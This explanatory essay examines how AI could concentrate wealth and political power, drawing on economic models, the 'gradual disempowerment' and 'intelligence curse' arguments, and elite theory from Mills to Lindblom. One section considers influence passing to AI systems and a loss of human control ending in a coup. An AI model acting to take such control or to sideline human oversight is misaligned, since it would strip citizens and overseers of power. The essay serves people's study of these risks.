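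When the differences are smaller, the process takes much longer. A family that owns 1% of all wealth and earns 7% a year, while everyone else earns 5%, needs about 240 years to own half. Wars, taxes and extravagant heirs usually interrupt the process before then. But Trammell and Patel expect returns to be many times higher once capital no longer needs workers. At 35% against 25%, the same family would need about 60 years, within one long lifetime.

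Such differences may last for several reasons. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Fast-growing AI companies often stay private, so ordinary savers cannot buy shares in them directly. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Founders of new firms have often become richer than the heirs to old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel argue that this will stop once AI systems owned by investors do the work of entrepreneurs. The wealthy may also find it easier to stop their heirs from spending everything, for instance with trusts that limit withdrawals.

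Trammell told Patel that a person who always wants more capital will save more than one who eventually has enough, and will therefore end up with most of the wealth. Nozick's reasoning about filters implies that if savers' wealth grows faster than spenders', savers will eventually be the richest, even if nobody intended that result.

### How chance alone can concentrate wealth

Wealth can become concentrated in a few hands even if nobody is more patient, talented or ambitious than anybody else. The physicist Anirban Chakraborti published a simple model of this in 2002, which the mathematician Bruce Boghosian and his colleagues later developed. It is called the yard-sale model, after the second-hand sales where people sometimes pay a little too much or too little.

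Two people meet and toss a fair coin for a stake. The stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth, since nobody can bet more than they have. Say that the fraction is 20%, and that a trader with $100 faces one who is much richer. On average the poorer trader neither gains nor loses. But if he wins once and loses once, in either order, he has $100 × 1.2 × 0.8 = $96. After 100 tosses, the median result is 50 wins and 50 losses, which leaves him with

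$100 × (1.2 × 0.8)^50 ≈ $13.

He needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. He can win a lot in those few cases, so his average stays at $100 even though he usually loses most of his money. The richer trader bets a tiny fraction of his own wealth, so the same tosses hardly affect him. In a large population that keeps trading like this, almost everything ends up with one person, and nobody can predict who it will be.

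The AI industry resembles the model in some ways. If a training run fails, a small developer may go bankrupt, while a company with a hundred times the money can try again next year. The winner will probably have made many good decisions, and people may find it hard to believe that much of its success was due to luck.

Trammell and Patel reach a related result from the Kelly rule, a formula for what fraction of your wealth to stake on each bet so that it grows fastest in the long run. For a bet that either doubles or loses the stake, the fraction is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning, so the rule is to stake 20% if the chance is 60% and nothing on a fair coin. They note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly by this rule will almost certainly come to own nearly everything, given enough time. Someone who starts poor can hope to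 catch up only by taking bigger risks, and will probably go bust.

The yard-sale model leaves out much of how a real economy works. Most trades benefit both sides, economies create new wealth, and people earn wages. In the example, the poorer trader typically loses about 2% of his wealth per toss, so a wage of that size would hold him steady. Boghosian's group found that a modest wealth tax, shared out equally, also stops one person from getting everything, although extreme concentration can return if the rich have a large enough advantage in each bet. The model is more worrying when combined with automation, because wages keep many people from running down their savings, and AI might take those wages away.

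### Whether cheap AI would spread the gains

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers working on such models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks rose from 9 to 47. Open-weight models push prices down further, because anyone with enough computing power can run one without paying its developer for access. If this continues, the companies that spend most on AI may earn little from it, and most of the benefit could go to their customers. Developers of the best closed models could charge a premium for only four months before a free model caught up.

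A four-month lead could matter more if AI sped up AI research, since a developer might then make several years' worth of progress in that time. The OECD warns that the total cost of using AI may rise even if the price per token falls, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use so many more tokens.

The usual reply to the argument from cheap AI is that the gains would go to other owners. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profit from a new technology has historically gone to people who owned something that became more useful because of it. Railways, for example, did more for people who shipped goods than for railway owners. With AI, the winners might be chipmakers or firms that replace their staff with cheap models. The rising rent on H100 chips fits this account, because better models have raised the income of the chips' owners. By contrast, owners of natural resources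 currently receive only about 5% of world income.

But the reply assumes that someone in the chain can keep the gain. If all accounting firms automate their work and compete for clients, fees fall and the clients benefit, including those who own no shares. Profits last only where something stays scarce or rivals can't enter. At the moment that describes chips better than models, and even Nvidia's position in chips is not secure. Epoch AI reports that four or five customers have provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and that Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, largely because it designs its own chips. Cheap AI would probably spread some of the gains very widely, but people who have lost their wages would still need an income to buy even cheap things.

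### A few people or a large class of owners

A shift of income from wages to capital would, by itself, produce a large rich class rather than a small elite. The top 1% of American households alone includes more than a million households. They and wealthy people elsewhere would become much richer, but they are far too numerous to make decisions together, and most of them have no say in how an AI company behaves.

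Compounding can concentrate wealth much further, provided the same people keep their advantage for decades. The yard-sale process can also leave one person with everything, but only if nothing replenishes other people's wealth. These are the two processes that could leave a handful of people with most of the wealth, and the two that taxes, inheritance and bad luck have most often interrupted.

High fixed costs concentrate control more than wealth. If only two developers survive, a few executives will decide what the best AI systems do and who may use them, but the profits may go to millions of shareholders and pension savers. Nvidia, for example, is a near-monopoly with a very large number of owners. A founder who keeps a controlling stake has both control and wealth. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, who could have the company pay out its profits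 but prefers to build more data centres. The millions of people who own part of Meta, directly or through funds, can't outvote him, though they can sell their shares if they disagree.

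## The view that governments would stop depending on their citizens

A government can tax a founder's fortune or break up the company, however rich the founder becomes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if governments slowly lost their reasons to act for the public. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems have never been able to run without people's work and consent. AI could end that dependence through many separate decisions to adopt it, each sensible for whoever makes it, even if nobody staged a coup or wanted the result.

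### Why states have needed people

People can steer institutions on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that institutions need people's work, and so can't treat them too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. A café sells coffee that people like because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

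States depend on taxpayers, most of whom pay voluntarily, and on officials, soldiers and police, who can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in schools and the rule of law. Both became democracies two generations later.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, take a much older example from MacInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze made excellent weapons but was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have them, and they dominated the battlefield. Ironworking later made it possible to arm much of the population. Mass infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

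These cases fit the argument, but being needed has often not been enough to give people a say. Slave-owners needed their slaves' labour but gave them no say, because they used force to stop the slaves from withholding it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a narrower claim to 80,000 Hours in January 2026. He said that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth. If so, people have been protected because they produce more when they are free. A state that got its growth from machines would lose that reason for leaving them free, though it might have others.

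### A firm, a ministry and a voter

Imagine an insurance company that employs 2,000 people to handle claims. A competitor has switched to AI and cut its prices by 15%. The directors like their staff, but the company is losing customers, so they stop hiring juniors and give the juniors' work to AI. Drago and Laine expect most large firms to start this way, since a hiring freeze saves money without the bad publicity of layoffs. The layoffs come later, in a recession or after a bad quarter.

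The employment ministry now collects less payroll tax and receives far more applications for benefits. Its officials take six weeks to answer an application, while an AI system takes a day and makes fewer mistakes, so the minister buys the system. She also closes the colleges that trained claims handlers, because their graduates can't find jobs. At the next election, a former claims handler has to choose between a party that would reopen the colleges and one that would tax AI companies to raise benefits by a fifth. He has rent to pay, so he votes for the higher benefits.

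Each of these decisions is easy to defend. Yet ten years later, most of the treasury's money comes from AI companies, the ministry can't pay benefits without its supplier, and the voter has no job and so can't strike. When the companies ask for lighter inspections, the minister has strong reasons to agree.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy state would correct a harmful economy, or the other way round, because people can use influence in one system to gain influence in another whether or not the public benefits. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Remedies can also move a problem from one system to another. Government benefits could replace citizens' lost wages, but would leave them dependent on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

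Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out with those people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave the extreme example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, an idea could spread widely without benefiting them, even if nobody is trying to mislead them. The former claims handler may then find it harder to work out which policies would protect him.

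The pressure to automate is uneven, though. An insurer that refuses to automate can go bankrupt, and an army that refuses might lose a war, but a benefits office has no competitor. Voters who dislike its AI system can insist on human officials at a modest cost. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries relying on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind countries that don't. This is plausible for weapons and research, but a rich country would lose little by keeping human judges or pension officials. Automation could therefore stall in institutions without competitors, including some that protect people from other institutions.

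### Who would direct the machines

Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that, if most people lost their influence, much of it would pass to AI systems rather than to a few other people. Ministers might ask an AI system which laws to pass, have it draft them, and later ask it what they mean. People would formally remain in charge, but politicians as well as citizens could lose influence over the important decisions. At the extreme, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations that humans neither understand nor want.

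The argument therefore leads to a small human elite only if a few people decide what the AI systems aim for and keep that ability. Ownership may not guarantee this. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that before the Industrial Revolution the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet it largely missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. The human owners of an AI economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's economy could end up in the same position.

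But the aristocrats lost out to people with ambitions of their own. Duvenaud's scenario assumes that AI systems faithfully follow their operators' instructions, and a faithful system would not try to replace its owner. The owner might still gradually lose control if checking every decision took so long that competitors pulled ahead. Even then, he could stop the system or change its instructions, which most people could not do. A small elite of owners and officials is therefore a plausible stage, even if it isn't the last one. Duvenaud thinks the gradual phase will probably end in a faster loss of control, such as a coup or a "quasi-cartel government".

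### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine pay more attention to money. They use the term "intelligence curse" for states and companies losing their incentive to invest in people once they have general AI. In their account, a government cares about its citizens because they bring in revenue, mainly through taxes, and because they affect its hold on power by voting or threatening to revolt.

A school can pay for itself if its pupils grow up to earn more and pay more tax. If AI did the jobs those pupils would have had, parents might still prefer human teachers, but the state would get no money back from hiring them. Drago and Laine add that a government that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind governments that spent the money on more AI.

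In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. If all other revenue halved and corporate taxes made up the difference, companies would provide about 56%. For companies to provide 75%, the share that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, other revenue would have to fall by about 72%. Drago and Laine regard such a shift as the sign that the curse is taking hold, so outsiders could watch for it in published budgets. If workers kept 20% or 30% of national income, governments would have less incentive to invest in people but would still gain by educating them.

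AI money differs from oil money in who owns the source. Oil states usually control their oil, so the income strengthens the ruler. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, and they can threaten to move them abroad. A government that got half its revenue from two such companies might no longer need its citizens, but it would badly need the companies. If a founder controlled each company, two people could have more influence over the budget than the whole electorate, even if neither had sought it. The founders would then direct the AI, which supplies the premise the argument was missing. If the government nationalised the companies, whoever led the government would direct the AI instead.

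### What oil states show

Rentier states live on income from a resource instead of taxing their people. Many have worse government and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern called the resource curse. Hadshar compared them with a future AI economy when she spoke to 80,000 Hours in March 2026. She suggested that Norway might have escaped the curse because oil provides a smaller share of its revenue.

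| Share of state revenue from oil or mining | Drago and Laine | Hadshar, speaking to 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 30% | About 30% |
| Saudi Arabia | 75% | About 70% for the Gulf states |
| Equatorial Guinea | – | About 90% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | About a third | – |

Drago and Laine cite a Norwegian petroleum website and International Monetary Fund reports for their figures, and these sources support Hadshar's estimates for Norway and the Gulf. Her 90% estimate for Equatorial Guinea is a rough guess.

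The Congolese figure is a problem for her suggestion. Mining provides about the same share of revenue there as oil does in Norway. Yet nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, according to a World Bank estimate that Drago and Laine quote, and the country has a long history of conflict and authoritarian rule. Norway is a stable democracy with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per person. The share of revenue that comes from resources doesn't explain the difference between the two countries.

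The amount of resource income per person alone doesn't determine whether a government provides for its citizens either. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil wealth.

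Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept that this happened in most Gulf monarchies, but they doubt the threat would work against a government whose AI could detect a revolt early and whose drones could defeat it. People's welfare can also improve without their gaining power, as in Oman, where children became far more likely to survive while the sultan still ruled.

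Norway was already a stable democracy, with capable officials, working courts and little corruption, when it discovered oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's strong democracies, which would also have their institutions in place before they earned money from AI. It is much less encouraging for other countries, and Drago and Laine note that by 2024 global freedom had declined for 19 years in a row.

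Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that rely on oil exports tend to be more authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) looked at how individual countries changed over the long run and found no such effect.

The two results are compatible if bad government makes countries depend on oil. Suppose two countries each earn $10 billion a year from oil. One has thriving industries and collects $25 billion in other taxes, while the other is so badly run that it collects only $2 billion. Oil then provides 29% of revenue in the first country and 83% in the second. Someone comparing those percentages might blame oil for the second country's troubles, although both countries earn the same amount from it. If much of the apparent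 resource curse arises this way, AI revenue would do less harm to a well-run state than Drago and Laine fear.

There are good reasons to expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse in oil states. Oil states still need human police, soldiers and officials, and oil can run out, which gives their rulers a reason to develop other industries. AI could replace the police as well as the taxpayers, and it would keep improving. But these reasons do not come from the oil states' experience, because no oil state has ever been able to do without people altogether.

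### Whether votes would still count

Democratic governments do not ignore retired and unemployed people, who are already in the position everyone would be in after full automation. Zershaaneh Qureshi raised this objection when she interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, adding that people campaigned for decades to win the vote and would find its removal outrageous. Pensions support her case, since governments spend heavily on people who will never work again, partly because those people vote. Drago and Laine's account allows for this, because the intelligence curse removes only the financial reason to care about citizens, not the electoral one.

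Hadshar agreed that a country like the United States probably wouldn't take the vote away. She expects elections to continue but decide less, as in her scenario of candidates competing over handouts, and noted that Russia holds elections without being democratic. She and Qureshi also discussed a slower danger, in which the first generation after automation might keep sharing power out of habit and conviction, but later generations could begin to ask why they should listen to people they don't need.

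Today's pensioners also have protections that a fully automated society might lack. Most working voters expect to retire and have parents who already have, so they have reason to protect pensioners. And when pensioners vote a government out, human officials and soldiers accept the result. A vote gives people leverage only if someone carries out the result. In an automated state, machines would do this, so the value of a vote would depend much more on whom they obeyed than on whether the voters had jobs. People without jobs could still remove their rulers if the machines followed the law, but rulers could ignore the vote if the machines obeyed whoever was in office.

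Unemployed voters might even have more influence for a while. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people living on a state income would have the time and a strong motive to become full-time activists. He sees this as a danger, because a government under constant pressure from rival groups would be unstable and have a reason to limit its citizens' power.

Voters should be able to notice if elections began to have less effect on policy. A change of government ought to bring some change in the military budget, the inspection of AI companies or the rules about who may use the strongest systems. If rival parties alternated in power for twenty years and none of these changed, despite clear promises to change them, voters would have good evidence that someone else was making these decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other signs, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems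 make and laws too complex for people to follow.

AI could also help people defend themselves. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, asked why AI systems acting in people's interests wouldn't warn them about what was happening and tell them how to vote. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope. But he worried that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War, and that governments may not let the public use AI that is good at organising protests against them. He also admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share of the income.

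Wiblin suggested that rivals might one day build an AI system that all of them could inspect and trust to enforce an agreement. Duvenaud agrees that AI should make coordination easier, but he worries that by then ordinary people might have too little influence to get a place in the negotiations.

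## The view that an elite with shared interests needs no plot

People who negotiate for companies, governments and armies might agree on most things before they meet. Sociologists and political scientists have long studied such elites, whose members hold high positions, want similar things and act accordingly without a common plan. They pursue their interests deliberately, and some of them want power, but they haven't agreed to work together. Similarly, two shopkeepers who both vote for lower business taxes share an interest even if they have never spoken.

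### People at the top who think alike

The sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) argued in *The Power Elite* that since the Second World War the heads of the largest corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch had come to make America's most important decisions. Congress and most pressure groups worked at what he called the middle levels of power, where they often blocked one another.

Mills thought these leaders were united partly because their institutions needed each other, and partly because they had similar lives. Most came from the top third by income and occupation, and they kept taking jobs in one another's institutions. In 1953, for example, John McCloy, a former president of the World Bank, became chairman of the Chase National Bank, and Winthrop Aldrich left Chase to become an ambassador. McCloy's successor at the World Bank had been a senior vice-president at Chase.

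Mills warned against guessing people's policies from their origins, since a rich man may champion the poor and a self-made man may serve the rich. He put more weight on how institutions choose whom to promote. A company that sells to the army benefits from hiring someone who knows the army, and a politician who depends on corporate decisions benefits from appointing someone from business. Each appointment is sensible, and after twenty years the people at the top resemble one another. This is the kind of filtering process Nozick described.

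Charles Wilson ran General Motors before he became defence secretary. Mills called the sale of shares by such appointees a "purifying ritual", because their friends, training and habits of mind still tied them to the corporate world. He thought Wilson was probably a man of solid integrity. Such a man can favour large companies for years without taking bribes or orders, and sincerely believe that he is serving the country.

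Mills denied that his account treated recent American history as a secret plot. He wrote that it rested on "quite impersonal grounds" and that no plot could have caused the elite's rise. But he also thought that the elite's members had planned and plotted once they held the positions to do so. His view is hard to refute because it is consistent with both the discovery of a plot and the absence of one.

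G. William Domhoff has developed a similar account since publishing *Who Rules America?* in 1967, but he gives a larger role to open institutions. Companies and wealthy families fund foundations, think tanks and discussion groups, where executives, academics and officials work out proposals that some of them later carry into government. In *There Are No Conspiracies*, Domhoff points out that the Council on Foreign Relations, a favourite subject of conspiracy theorists, has nearly 3,000 members, issues annual reports and gives access to its historical archives. Members of such a network can coordinate in public. Executives who read the same report may reach the same view of a bill without discussing it, and leaders ignore or replace experts who step too far outside the consensus.

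Domhoff concludes that no conspiracy theory is credible on any issue. That goes too far, since he also describes how the Reagan administration secretly funded Nicaraguan rebels in defiance of Congress, through a scheme that included an illegal arms delivery to Iran. People agreed on a secret, unlawful plan, which is a conspiracy in the ordinary sense. Domhoff's evidence supports the narrower claim that top officials authorised such actions and no hidden group stood above them. This is a reason to doubt that a secret committee directs the AI companies and the government, but it gives much less reason to doubt that a president and a company head could make a secret deal.

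Domhoff's elite is also much larger. He describes a leadership group of many thousands, acting for wealthy families that number several million, whereas five people hold the power in the three histories of 2040. Shared interests may explain how a broad elite gets its way, but something else would have to make it that small. AI could contribute. Domhoff observes that doctors, lawyers and academics have little political power but go along with the system because they live well and control their own work. If AI did that work, the people at the top would either lose these allies or stop needing them.

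In 2017 Domhoff told UC Santa Cruz that the levers of influence were the same as in the 1930s. Others think Mills's picture is out of date. *The Power Elite at 50* (Dandaneau, 2006) reports Alan Wolfe's objections that global businesses need national elites less and that the military's share of the economy has fallen. Domhoff thinks Mills still describes the higher circles well but left no room for the civil rights movement. Mills published *The Power Elite* in 1956, during the Montgomery bus boycott, when people his theory treated as nearly powerless forced a city to desegregate its buses.

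### Oligarchy inside organisations

In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels studied the socialist parties of his day, especially the German Social Democrats, and found that a few people ran even these parties. Their members believed in equality and were trying to abolish elites, so the tendency for elites to form was probably general.

A party with 10,000 members can't debate everything together. If each member spoke for five minutes, one debate would take more than 800 hours. So the members elect officials, who learn the procedures, run the party's newspapers, control its funds and know things that ordinary members don't. A former metalworker turned full-time official would lose his salary and some status if he returned to the factory, so he works hard to keep his post. The members are busy and grateful, and they re-elect him. Michels called this tendency the "iron law of oligarchy".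 It needs no plot, and it can happen even when it goes against everyone's stated beliefs.

Michels's "iron law of oligarchy" has exceptions. Lipset, Trow and Coleman's *Union Democracy* (1956) described an American printers' union in which two rival parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. Domhoff says that researchers in his own tradition disagree with Michels because they think members can organise to take control of their institutions. AI could help either leaders or members. A public body that supervised AI companies might depend on the few of its staff who understood the systems, but cheap AI could also help ordinary members check the accounts and question their leaders.

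### Who runs the state, and what the state needs

Mills and Domhoff pay close attention to who holds high office, but two Marxists disagreed about whether that matters. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), Ralph Miliband showed that many ministers, judges and senior officials in Western countries came from business or from well-off families, which he thought helped explain why states protect business. Nicos Poulantzas replied the same year that their backgrounds did not matter, because a state in a capitalist economy would serve capital whoever staffed it. Miliband objected that this view left officials no real choices and made it hard to explain why a democracy differs from a fascist state.

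If miners' children took every senior post in the government, Miliband's emphasis implies that policy would shift noticeably towards workers, while Poulantzas's implies that it would hardly change. The two were closer than their quarrel suggests, since Miliband also wrote about the pressure that investors put on governments. But Poulantzas never explained very clearly what would force the miners' children to behave like their predecessors.

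The sociologist Fred Block argued in a 1977 essay, which Jacobin republished as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, that the people who manage a state need a working economy, whatever their politics. It provides their tax revenue, and the public turns against them when unemployment rises. Most economic activity depends on private investment, so investors collectively have a veto over policy, even though each of them is only thinking about profit.

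Block illustrates this with a left-wing government that wins an election and attempts large reforms. Currency traders expect inflation, so they sell. If the government persists, prices rise and money leaves the country, so it imposes controls on prices, imports and currency exchange. Those controls threaten individual firms, which stop investing. People lose their jobs, shops run short of goods, and the government loses power at an election or in a coup. Block therefore considers conspiracies against such a government "basically superfluous".

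One of his models was Chile under Salvador Allende. But the United States did conspire against Allende, and a Senate inquiry later documented the CIA's payments to his opponents. Chile therefore can't show that investors would have brought Allende down on their own.

Charles Lindblom gave the simplest version in *The Market as Prison* (1982). In *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, Farrelly (2007) explains Lindblom's argument that nobody can compel people to invest or hire, so governments have to induce them. Many reforms therefore bring their own punishment through unemployment or slow growth. Some voters would like the minimum wage doubled overnight, but no party promises this because the losses would outweigh the gains.

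Suppose that companies plan to build twenty data centres in a country. Each would return 11% a year, and the owners could earn 10% elsewhere. A new levy that cut the return to 9% would send all twenty projects abroad. Each would go even if the other nineteen stayed, so this wouldn't even be tacit coordination, in which rivals act alike because each anticipates the others' responses. A minister who foresees this won't propose the levy. No company has threatened anyone, so a historian would find no signs of pressure in the ministry's files.

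The veto has limits. If each data centre returned 20%, the same levy would reduce that to 18%, and the owners would still build. A government can tax an investment more heavily without losing it if the investment is unusually profitable or can't easily go elsewhere.

According to a 1978 review of his book *Politics and Markets* in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom thought companies also bargained for subsidies, tariffs and tax rebates, and spent far more on politics than unions could. Mobil Oil paid for a newspaper advertisement attacking his argument. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* finds the same privileged position in Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

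Block notes that investors lose their veto over government policy in major wars, when the state controls the movement of capital and military orders keep factories busy. They also lose much of it in depressions, because they have already stopped investing and can't threaten to stop again. States have expanded most at such times. If AI caused mass unemployment, or if a government treated competition over AI as a war, governments might have similar freedom. How they used it would depend on the officials and parties in charge. Skocpol (1980) compared neo-Marxist theories with the history of the New Deal and found that all of them gave too little weight to state and party organisations.

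When investment becomes concentrated, Lindblom's mechanism also changes from an impersonal veto into leverage that one person can use deliberately. If ten thousand firms each provide a tiny part of the investment, none can punish a government alone. But a few American technology firms now do much of the investing in AI. The head of one of them knows what cancelling a project would do to a minister's plans, and can say so in a meeting.

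### Whose preferences become policy

If shared interests protect the rich, policy should follow their preferences more closely than other people's. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of income, and recorded the positions of major interest groups. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

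When Gilens and Page looked separately at the preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups, each seemed to matter. When they put all three into one statistical model, the estimated effect of average citizens' preferences fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. A policy change had about an 18% chance of adoption when a fifth of the affluent supported it, and about a 45% chance when four-fifths did.

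However, rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) used the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or about 90%. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. Deciding those 185 cases by coin toss would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time.

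Gilens and Page accept that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but think this is largely because the affluent want the same ones. This makes little practical difference while the two groups agree. AI could make them disagree more often, since automation would affect a family that lives on wages very differently from one that lives on shares.

The study is weaker evidence about a tiny elite. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, an income that two experienced teachers might have together but not one typical of an AI company's founder. The model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it left out most of what decides whether a policy passes. Gilens and Page measured only whose preferences became policy, so their results fit Mills's account of shared outlooks and Lindblom's account of investment equally well.

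### AI in an existing oligarchy

In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Paul Krugman (2026) thinks AI would probably have done limited harm if it had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were strongly progressive and the government enforced antitrust law. Instead it is arriving when a handful of billionaires already have enormous wealth and political influence, which he regards as both a cause and an effect of policies that favour them. On this view, AI strengthens an existing oligarchy, and nobody has to plan a new one. Krugman allows that AI's effects may provoke a backlash.

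The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz explains in more detail where such wealth comes from. In *The Market Power of Technology* (2023), he argues that an innovator's temporary monopoly tends to last unless policy restrains it, because a leading company can keep improving its technology and buy up challengers. The profits then bring political influence. *Artificial Power* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, applies a similar argument to the AI boom. It argues that AI extends the power of companies that already controlled data, cloud computing and access to customers, and that talk of superhuman AI and of a race with China helps those companies resist regulation.

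Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, goes much further, though he presents his scenario as a tail risk rather than a forecast. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals loosen the rules for AI companies. This helps the companies take over other industries, such as energy and logistics, until they can cut off a whole country from software it depends on, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. Elites then no longer see a reason to pay for public education or a basic income, as in the intelligence curse.

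The early steps follow Lindblom's logic, in which ministers make concessions because they need growth. Carvalho admits that these steps depend on how easily competitors can catch up with the leading developers. His later steps assume that rich people would all want the same thing, which is less certain. The owner of a supermarket chain needs customers with money, so she might support a basic income that the owner of an automated mine would oppose.

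People can also share an interest while having little else in common. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that large technology companies and populist politicians are converging against regulators, independent courts and international rules. The companies want to expand quickly, and the politicians want to act without interference. They don't need to agree on anything or to have attended the same schools. Such an alliance could break easily, for example if a populist's voters began to lose their jobs to AI.

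### What would count against the view

Anyone who looks for shared interests can find them almost anywhere. If a government deregulates AI, a supporter of this view can say the elite got what it wanted. If the government regulates AI, they can say the big companies wanted to keep out smaller rivals. If those companies' executives quarrel in public, they can say the executives still agree on what matters. A theory that can explain all of these outcomes equally well doesn't help predict which one will happen.

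Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, made this complaint in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). He noted that if the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can always suppose that hidden leaders stand behind them, and then others behind those. Dahl wanted researchers who claimed that an elite rules to define its members, find a fair sample of important decisions in which its preferences conflicted with those of other groups, and show that it regularly won.

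Dahl applied this approach to the city of New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961), looking at urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He found that different people were influential in each, with little overlap apart from the mayor. Dahl and others who found power divided in this way became known as pluralists. Domhoff later went back to New Haven's records and concluded that business leaders had shaped the redevelopment plans more than Dahl realised.

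Counting decisions has a more basic problem. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that powerful people can keep an issue from ever coming up for a decision. Dahl's sample would miss these cases, such as that of the minister who never proposes the levy. However, defenders of the theory could also appeal to invisible power to dismiss any evidence against it.

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson tested whether a powerful company could get its way without openly campaigning for it. He compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several large employers, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated, did not pass one until 1962, even though the company took little open part in the debate. Because two towns can differ in many ways, Crenson also compared a larger sample of cities.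 His method could at least have shown the theory to be wrong, since Gary could have acted as early as East Chicago did.

Researchers could make similar comparisons for AI. If Mills is right, countries where officials often move to and from AI companies should regulate those companies more lightly than countries where such moves are rare. If Lindblom is right, these moves should matter less than whether companies can take their investment elsewhere. A data centre is hard to move once built, so a government that expects no further projects should be fairly free to tax it. If such governments still didn't tax their data centres when voters wanted them to, fear of losing investment would be a poor explanation, and researchers would have more reason to examine ministers' friends and former employers.

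## The view that unplanned concentration comes first and a seizure follows

People who became powerful without planning to could still decide to make their power permanent. Rose Hadshar thinks that if power becomes extremely concentrated, both slow economic and technological change and deliberate power-seeking will probably have contributed. Her article for 80,000 Hours describes three processes that could reinforce one another: power grabs, growing wealth, and damage to the public's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. She reports that the experts she consulted disagree about which matters most.

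### Three processes that feed one another

If the head of an AI company illegally takes control of a ministry, he can give his company the ministry's contracts and hide its records from the public. The contracts make him richer, and the money helps him gain influence over the next institution. Secrecy makes both steps easier because the public can't object to what it doesn't know about.

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that wealth could also lead to better understanding. A billionaire who wants to understand something complicated today has to pay people who work at human speed. With enough computing power, he could put millions of AI copies on the question at once and understand events long before anyone else.

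Whether such a loop gets out of control depends on how much of an advantage comes back after each turn. If a unit of influence brings in enough money to buy a further g units, and so on, the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), provided g is less than 1.

If g is 0.5, the original advantage doubles and then stops growing. If g is 0.9, it grows tenfold before stopping. If g is 1 or more, it keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Today g is presumably well below 1, since even the richest people can't dictate national policy.

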